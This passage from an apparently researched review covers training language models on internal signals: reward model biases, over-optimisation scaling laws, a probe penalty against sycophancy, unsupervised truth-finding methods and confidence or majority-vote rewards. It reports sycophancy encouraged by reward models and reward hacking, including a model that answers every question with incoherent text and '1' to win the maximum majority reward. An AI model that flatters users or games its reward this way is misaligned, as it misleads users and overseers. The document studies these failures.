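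They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but models built from Alibaba's Qwen family still differed from both.

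The gap was also striking in the reward models of Yang and colleagues, even after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Christian and colleagues suggest that preserving the network's ability to generate text may also preserve its biases, though they say confirming this would require a more targeted experiment. If they are right, the technique that helps a reward model with unfamiliar questions also makes it harder for raters to correct its values.

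These results come mostly from one-word answers, so they don't show how much the bias affects paragraph-length answers. They still matter for Byrnes's plan to find an AI's concept of human flourishing and reward whatever activates it. Two networks that learned this concept from different text could give different weight to freedom and love within it.

### The feedback inside a tuned policy

Training on a reward model's scores also changes the policy's activations, and a probe on those activations might recover what the policy learned to pursue. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) defines "learned feedback patterns" as activation patterns that arise during this training and improve the model's performance on it.

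In their simplest task, Marks and colleagues rewarded small language models for writing positive text. They used a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, and the reward was the sum of the ratings in a passage, divided by 5 and limited to between −10 and +10. They then took activations from the five layers that had changed most and compressed them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a small number of active features.

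To build the probe's training data, the experimenters compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as a positive signal, and the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as a negative one. The probe learned to predict these signals, and the experimenters compared its predictions with the original word ratings. As a further check, GPT-4 described individual features and judged which were relevant to the training task. The probe and GPT-4 picked out similar features.

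The experimenters still set the signs by deciding in advance which sentences were positive. In another task they rewarded toxic answers, so they swapped the positive and negative examples. A probe of this kind is meant to recover whatever the training rewarded, which could be harmful, so it is more useful for checking what a model has learned than for providing a better reward.

### Over-optimisation

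Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

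They measured optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from where they started. With d as the square root of this divergence, and R as the gain in gold score, two formulas fitted the results:

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score;
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

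In both formulas, α reflects the initial improvement and β the damage from further optimisation. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers, and the whole gain is gone by d = 4. The proxy score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

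Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

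Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them too. Preserving pretrained representations did help in Yang and colleagues' experiments. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling, their method reached a gold score of 1.5, against 0.5 for an ordinary reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the ordinary models' gold scores began to fall early in training, while the new method's scores kept rising.

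More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. If data is the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. Beyond the point where K matches log M, allowing the policy to move further brings no extra benefit and risks over-optimisation.

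High accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with language models as judges that wrote out their verdicts. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training, while the other judge's policy peaked at 961.

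The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold model answered without reasoning, which may have favoured judges that also answered without reasoning. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Models produced all the gold scores in these experiments, so a falling score shows that the judge and the gold model have come to disagree, and only suggests that people would agree with the gold model.

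### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, combined an ordinary reward model with a probe for one named concept. Sycophancy means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, and reward models often encourage it, perhaps because raters like answers that agree with them. The researchers collected answers with labels for sycophancy, ran them through UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and fitted a linear probe to its activations. They then subtracted the probe's score S from the reward model's score R:

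R̂ = R − λS.

They chose λ so that, across different answers to the same request, the penalty λS varied three-quarters as much as the original reward R. If R typically varied by 2 points and S by 3, λ would be 0.5. An answer with R = 4 and S = 3 would score 2.5, lower than an answer with R = 3 and S = −1, which would score 3.5.

OpenChat-3.5, another model, gave feedback on 300 poems. The user claimed to like the poem, claimed to dislike it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive when the user gave an opinion than when they gave none. The gap is how much more often this happened for poems the user claimed to like than for those they claimed to dislike, in percentage points. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero. As the number of answers to choose from increased, up to 32, selecting the best by R widened the gap and selecting the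 best by R̂ narrowed it.

The reward model's activations contained usable information about sycophancy even though its output favoured sycophantic answers. This is the clearest evidence here for reading a named concept instead of relying on the overall score. The final measure did not depend on the probe, so the improvement was more than a better probe score.

However, the test applied little optimization pressure. Choosing the best of 32 answers gives a KL divergence of about 2.5, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to about 10. Papadatos and Freedman did no reinforcement learning, so the policy could not learn wording that the probe would miss. They also left the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and maintaining general performance to later work.

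An ordinary reward model is therefore a kind of readout, but its target is a mixture of whatever raters prefer. The long use of reward models shows that training on a number computed from activations is practical. This use does not test Byrnes's central claim, because reward models normally take only the finished text as input and so give behaviorist rewards. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward models' weights stayed fixed while the policy trained against them, and the gold score still fell. The proxy and gold scores can therefore decouple even when the policy can change the scorer's activations only through the text it writes.

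## Can a model's own consistency supply training labels?

Labels from people or larger models can be wrong, especially when a case is too hard for the labellers to judge. Some researchers have therefore tried to get labels from the model itself, using the fact that true statements must be consistent with each other. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, then "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" is false. A program can check that the two statements get opposite labels without knowing which statement is true.

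### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this idea to fit a truth probe without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

A language model with fixed weights processes both texts, and the experimenter saves the activations, h⁺ for the "Yes" text and h⁻ for the "No" text. The most obvious difference between the texts is the last word. To remove its effect on the activations, the experimenter subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each h⁺, and the average of all the "No" texts from each h⁻. The remaining difference within a pair should mostly reflect which text is true.

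The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ = σ(w·h⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(w·h⁻ + b). Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by returning 0.5 for every text. The second term penalizes this because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

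Suppose the probe returns 0.9 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 for the "No" version. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Returning 0.5 for both would give a loss of 0.25, and returning 0.9 for both would give 1.45. To answer the question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here the average is 0.85, which means "Yes".

The loss would also be 0.05 if the probe returned 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", so it can't be used to distinguish a truth probe from a falsehood probe. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the more accurate one, which requires a small amount of outside information. They also describe a way to choose the right reading without labels, in principle.

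"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of six models on ten datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. The averages exclude one model that had already trained on most of these datasets. For the other five, the probe trained without labels was 71.2% accurate, against 67.2% for the models' direct answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with true labels. In a further test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. The direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have repeated the errors while still representing the truth, but the drop may instead have come from the unfamiliar prompt, since a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

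A simpler method that doesn't use the consistency loss did almost as well, with an average accuracy of 70.1%. It finds the direction along which the differences h⁺ − h⁻ vary most, known as the first principal component.

### Many features are consistent

The case for Contrast-Consistent Search assumes that few features other than truth satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Let f be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe that returns p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f has the loss

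[f − (1 − (1 − f))]² + min(f, 1 − f)² = 0 + 0 = 0.

A perfect truth probe can't achieve a lower loss than probes that give other answers. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that one can turn any probe into another that has the same loss and gives any chosen set of answers.

The theorems establish that such probes exist, but most of them may not be linear, and training may never find them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt containing a film review. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%). Many of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

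Opinions are common in real datasets. When the prompt included the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt only established that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes then predicted her wrong answers to new questions about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Two other unsupervised methods kept their accuracy in that experiment.

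Logistic regression trained on the true labels worked well in all of these tests, so the activations still encoded the correct answer. The unsupervised probes had found whichever feature was most prominent, or "salient", in the activations.

Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, which people could list and choose from. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting internet text means keeping track of what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be consistent. They expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem, though they call this speculation. They also admit that their probes may not have tracked Alice's opinion, because a probe that detected whether two words in the prompt matched would have given the same results.

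### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for the labels directly instead of for a direction in the activations. The method uses a pretrained model's probabilities to compute a two-part score for a whole set of labels at once.

The first is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others:

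P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples).

Here D is the set of labelled examples, and yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ. Suppose D contains the claims "3 + 4 = 7", "5 + 5 = 10" and "2 + 2 = 5". With the labels true, true and false, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other two, for a total log probability of −0.32. With the labels true, false and true, there is no obvious pattern, so the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of −4.6.

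Mutual predictability has an easy cheat, which is to give every example the same label. The second part of the score, I(D), therefore counts pairs of labels that contradict each other. Two different answers to one sum can't both be true, and neither can "answer A is better than B" and "answer B is better than A". The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the balance. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, at which a contradiction costs only about as much as a fall of a few per cent in the probability of one label. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them explicitly.

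Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. The search builds up a good set step by step:

1. It picks a few examples, typically eight, gives them random labels and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that could contradict existing labels are about 100 times more likely to come up.
3. It gives that example whichever label the model finds most probable in view of the other labels.
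4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It compares the new score with the old one. It keeps any improvement, and keeps a change that lowers the score with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

For example, the random start may have labelled "5 + 5 = 8" as true. When "5 + 5 = 10" comes up and contradicts that label, the search can make the new claim true and the old one false, and compare the scores. Early on, the search also accepts some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a poor start. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about 2% at step 1,000. The search took between two and four steps per label on average.

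### How the labels compare with true and human ones

Wen and colleagues either trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels or put the labels in the prompt as examples, then measured accuracy on new cases. The 8-billion-parameter model judged solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The 70-billion-parameter model handled the other tasks. In TruthfulQA, the model judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and in Alpaca it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two answers.

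| Task | Reference labels | Internal Coherence Maximization | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-Consistent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (true labels) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (true labels) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one human rater per pair) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% (true labels) | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

The last task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Wen and colleagues chose it because models are much better at it than people. Five hired annotators were 60% accurate on 100 test pairs, compared with about 80% for the model. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out this ability. If such results hold more widely, a model's own labels could be most useful for tasks where human labels are least accurate.

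Training on the labels also worked better than training on an equally accurate set with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. The same property could be harmful in another setting, since a model learns errors that follow a pattern more easily than random ones.

Internal Coherence Maximization fails when the intended concept is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems, defining the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and the method did no better than chance.

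Wen and colleagues accept Farquhar and colleagues' criticism of Contrast-Consistent Search, and argue that mutual predictability answers it. Mutual predictability does rule out arbitrary features such as the number of letters in a question, which a language model would struggle to infer from examples. But it may not exclude the beliefs of a political group, because a model that knows the group well can predict one of its opinions from the others.

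*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies Internal Coherence Maximization to the values of different personas, such as people from a given country. On survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, the method's labels led to 71.7% accuracy, against 71.2% for true labels. Compared with direct prompting, accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. People in these countries disagree about many things, so if the method can find coherent answers for each country, the choice of persona decides between their values, rather than coherence.

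The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why these methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. A large model could fit a small set of labels in many ways, and the paper argues for preferring the answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint likelihood, because that model is the best available summary of a huge amount of text. This is a good reason to expect coherent labels to be better than random ones. But coherence, like Li and colleagues' probability-based reward, does not protect against a false belief that many writers repeat.

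### An assistant without human labels

For their largest test, Wen and colleagues started from the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used their method to label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", then fine-tuned the model into a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and instruction following.

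The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, and it learned up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. A production reward model for the larger Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the comparison doesn't directly measure people's preferences. People had chosen the words "helpful, harmless, and honest", and Wen and colleagues expect that people would still need to check whether a model interprets such instructions as intended.

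The reward models themselves differed more. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the one trained on its own 5,000 labels reached an accuracy of 0.79. It beat a reward model trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but scored lower on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two hard parts of the test, most reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66.

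An earlier version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* used smaller Claude models, and in those experiments the method beat human labels. Its reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for the human-labelled one, and the assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons. With a stronger model, the two approaches tied. Wen and colleagues still expect the method to beat human labels once models are broadly better than people at the relevant tasks, but nobody can yet test this on a general assistant.

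### Simpler methods and a failed replication

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of Internal Coherence Maximization matter. They measured how far each simpler method closed the performance gap between asking a pretrained model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of that gap. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so they must help by clarifying the task and its format.

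The most useful parts of the full method were consistency and bootstrapping (putting the model's own predictions into the next prompt as examples). Together they closed 83% to 100% of the gap. For models fine-tuned on the resulting labels, the equivalent figure was 91% to 99%. This suggests that matching true labels is not a very demanding test on these datasets, and that the elaborate search adds little.

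They also failed to reproduce the original results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Someone with true labels could stop the search at peak accuracy, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has them.

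A separate problem with the TruthfulQA result is that the consistency check for that dataset relied on the true labels, according to Shrivastava and colleagues. The check required all answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. For a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, the listed answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all count as false. If the model recognises one of them as false, the check requires the other three to be labelled false as well. The 90.9% in the table may therefore overstate what the model could work out without labels.

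### When another feature is more salient than truth

All these datasets are convenient in other ways. They contain about as many true cases as false ones, every case has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack each of these conveniences. They tested methods including Contrast-Consistent Search, principal components and bootstrapping. They did not run Internal Coherence Maximization, and treated bootstrapping as a method that needs much less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

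The first experiment added distractions to pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss seems to depend on how salient the distraction is to the model, and a professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation.

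The results on political statements were more worrying. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Even when the prompt was about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. Only combinations of many principal components avoided this problem, but they had it in a similar test on online comments, where the prompt was about sexual content and most methods responded at least as strongly to toxicity.

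Imbalanced training data also caused problems. The researchers used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software, and trained on sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is guessing. Only a probe trained on labelled easy cases scored above 0.75. But imbalance did not always lower performance. On GSM8K, two unsupervised probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers, and worse when every solution was right.

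The third test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but every method tested was about equally confident about both. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapping came to label all politically liberal answers as correct, so the model's labels were coherent but expressed political opinions.

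Attempts to repair these failures have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) deals with distracting features in Contrast-Consistent Search by grouping similar pairs and normalising the activations in each group separately. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the professor problem, it made no appreciable difference. Combining many probes, or mixing unsupervised training with labelled easy cases, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail unnoticed in real use. If people wanted to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that no human would notice, they would have no true labels to check whether the detector was responding to something else.

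### Where the pressure falls

In these failures, the signal was measuring the wrong thing before any model trained on the labels, so they are not examples of decoupling. Whether training would make a good signal worse depends on the order of events.

In the basic form of Internal Coherence Maximization, the model's weights stay fixed during the search for labels. The search can exploit flaws in the score, for instance by giving every example the same label, but it can't change the model to make a bad set of labels easier to predict. Training happens afterwards, on fixed labels. If a trainer fits a reward model to those labels and optimises a policy against it, the policy can over-optimise that reward model just as it could one built from human labels.

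Repeating the cycle weakens this protection. For Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues used a faster version that divides the examples into groups. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the labels of all the groups but one, used that copy to relabel the remaining group, and repeated this for every group. They then trained the model itself on the new labels and could start another round. From the second round on, the model that judges whether the labels are predictable has already trained on them.

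Shrivastava and colleagues found that training can fail when a model repeatedly labels its own data. They had a model label 512 examples with one of their simple methods, trained it on those labels, and then had the updated model label the next 512. With about 2,000 training examples, this worked nearly as well as training on true labels. With about 30,000, true labels added about 10 percentage points of accuracy, while the model's own labels usually added nothing, and in some runs accuracy fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once, before training, prevented this collapse, but the extra data still gave no benefit, and with one of the methods it did worse than repeated labelling on the small datasets. They did not try this with Internal Coherence Maximization because it would have taken too much compute. In reinforcement learning that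 rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, the labels can change even more often, at every update.

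## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence?

Most experiments that train a model on an internal signal reward a language model for being confident, or for reaching the same answer each time it attempts a question. Confidence and agreement are not value-laden concepts like honesty or human flourishing, so these experiments don't directly test the proposals of Byrnes and others. But they do follow a signal through hundreds of updates to the network that produces it. Most use mathematics problems with known answers. Researchers withhold the answers from training and use them to check whether the signal still tracks correctness.

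### Rewards for confidence and agreement

A language model is more confident when its probabilities for the next token are concentrated on a few tokens. Entropy measures the opposite, the spread of the probability:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability of token j. One confidence reward is the average entropy over an answer of n tokens, with a minus sign:

r(x, y) = −(1/n) Σ Hₜ.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a related measure called self-certainty. It is the average KL divergence between U, a distribution that gives all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, and the model's own distribution πₜ at each step t:

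r(x, y) = (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ), where KL(U ‖ πₜ) = −(1/V) Σ log(V·pⱼ).

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If each has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 and the self-certainty is 0. If one token has 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy falls to 0.94 and the self-certainty rises to 0.43. If one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. Entropy can't fall below zero, but self-certainty keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely.

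Agreement rewards don't use these probabilities. The trainer samples several answers to a question and gives a reward of 1 to each sample whose final answer is the most common one, and 0 to the rest. *TTRL* (2025) applies this reward to a benchmark's own questions, without their answers, which is called test-time reinforcement learning. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ordinary training sets. All these signals are live in their standard forms.

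### A right majority and a wrong one

Suppose a shirt costs £80 after a 20% discount, and a model is asked for the original price. The right answer is £100, but a common mistake is to add 20% to £80 and get £96. The model answers eight times, giving £100 five times and £96 three times. With a reward of 1 for £100 and 0 for £96, the average reward is 0.625, so each £100 answer has an advantage of +0.375 and each £96 answer has an advantage of −0.625. The update therefore makes the right answer more likely.

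A weaker model answers £96 five times and £100 three times. The advantages are the same numbers with the answers swapped, and the trainer cannot distinguish the two cases, so the update makes the wrong answer, £96, more likely.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated updates lead. Let p be the current probability of the majority answer, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The policy that best balances the reward against the penalty gives the majority answer the probability

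p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the probability of the majority answer rises from 0.625 to 0.82, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds. For the weaker model, whose majority answer is wrong, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.375 to 0.03. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. Once all eight samples agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer affects training.

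He and colleagues call this process sharpening, because it strengthens whatever the model already preferred. They prove that if the majority answer to a question never changes, and every update raises its probability, the policy ends up always giving that answer, and they extend the analysis to confidence rewards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a simple argument for the entropy reward in *No Free Lunch*. The average reward is the negative of the policy's entropy, so maximising it makes the policy less uncertain, and the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right.

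Researchers have proposed ways to stop a wrong majority from growing. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an external tool to check the answers, so that a common wrong answer does not always win the vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the size of the majority and how often the leading answer has recently changed to decide when to intervene. Neither measure requires labels.

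### The reported gains

Zhao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They compared rewards based on self-certainty and majority voting with an ordinary reward for matching the true answer. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval tests reasoning about what programs do.

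| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The label-free rewards worked almost as well as true answers on mathematics, and self-certainty worked better on code, although the training set contained no code problems. The LiveCodeBench result depends on how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Without that penalty, the model trained on self-certainty scored 8.1%, slightly worse than before training.

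Larger models improved too. Training with self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on MATH500 from 67.4% to 77.0%, while training with true answers raised it to 75.8%. OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, rose from 30.2% to 37.2% with self-certainty and to 37.4% with true answers. Self-certainty may also help prepare a model for ordinary training. Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.2% on MATH500 after one pass through the data with self-certainty and then one with true answers, compared with 64.4% after two passes with true answers.

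Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority reward and measured its average accuracy on three sets of competition problems not in the training data. At its peak, the model scored about twice as high as before training. For two of the three training sets, this peak matched the one reached by training on true answers.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on the test questions, without answers. For a stricter comparison, they took a majority vote among 32 answers before and after training, and the vote was only a little more accurate after training. If the untrained model could already find most of these answers by voting, much of the effect of training was to make a single attempt as accurate as a vote.

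### Learning to finish an answer

Some of the early improvement has little to do with mathematics. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but the model initially answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. Most of the rise must come from learning to respond in the expected way.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by separating correctness from format. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on an internal reward and sorted its MATH500 answers by whether they were right and whether they appeared in the required answer box. Before training, 260 answers were right and correctly formatted, and another 31 were right but badly formatted. After 20 updates, the figures were 288 and 1. The benchmark score had risen, but the total number of right answers had slipped from 291 to 289. After 40 updates it was down to 261. (The paper's text gives 235 for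 this last total, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

One of their examples shows how rewarding confidence can first help and then hurt. The problem is to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The correct answer is −13x + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the remainder, but then kept reconsidering whether to write it as 3 − 13x and ran out of space before giving a final answer. After 40 updates with the entropy reward, it solved the problem and stopped. After 80, it used a quicker method, added the x terms incorrectly, and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

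Zhang and colleagues link this to words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which tend to appear where the model is uncertain. A reward for low entropy discourages these words. In one model trained on self-certainty, their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates. With fewer of them, the model dithers less at first, but later it also checks less. This account fits the examples, but the word counts show only that the two changes happened together.

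### When accuracy turns down

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy usually peaked at around 20 updates. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% at update 20, then fell to 45.4% by update 80. With the two entropy-based rewards, training of the same model broke down entirely within 40 updates. Other combinations of model and reward lasted longer. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B improved from 59.1% to 79.8% by update 60, though its accuracy on a small set of harder questions fell from 50.0% to 30.8% by update 80. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B got worse on MATH500 and GSM8K from the start.

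Shafayat et al. saw accuracy peak after about 400 to 600 updates on DAPO, a set of roughly 17,000 competition problems. Using the same problems with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, He et al. tuned the settings for five rewards. Nearly all settings eventually failed, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

These step counts aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different numbers of problems per update. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 20 updates covered 2,560 problems. In Shafayat and colleagues' study, 400 to 600 updates covered 6,400 to 9,600. The most stable runs by He and colleagues went through the whole dataset about four times, or nearly 70,000 problems counting repeats.

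By the end of training, after 1,200 updates, Shafayat and colleagues' model responded to every question with incoherent text followed by the answer "1". This earned the maximum reward, since all the samples for a question agreed. The reward had jumped just as accuracy on the held-out tests collapsed. In another study, He and colleagues saw a similar split. The majority reward kept rising even as it became a worse match for the reward that true answers would have given.

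Other rewards fail in ways that follow from their formulas. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of 0.12, while a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of 0.006. A reward based on overall probability therefore favours short answers, even if the model is less sure of each token. Averaging the log probability over the tokens makes the longer answer score higher, but the model can then raise its score by adding predictable text. Experiments by He and colleagues produced overly brief answers with the first kind of reward and repetition with the second. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the entropy reward, it ended up writing the same character over and over.

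Self-certainty has a better record. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on it for two passes through the MATH problems, about 117 updates, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The model's scores also separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly than they did after training with true answers, so the signal was still useful. But Zhang and colleagues used the same model, problems, penalty and number of problems per update, and saw a steep decline by update 80. Small differences in set-up may matter a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues first applied their recipe to larger models, training collapsed at once, and they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers.

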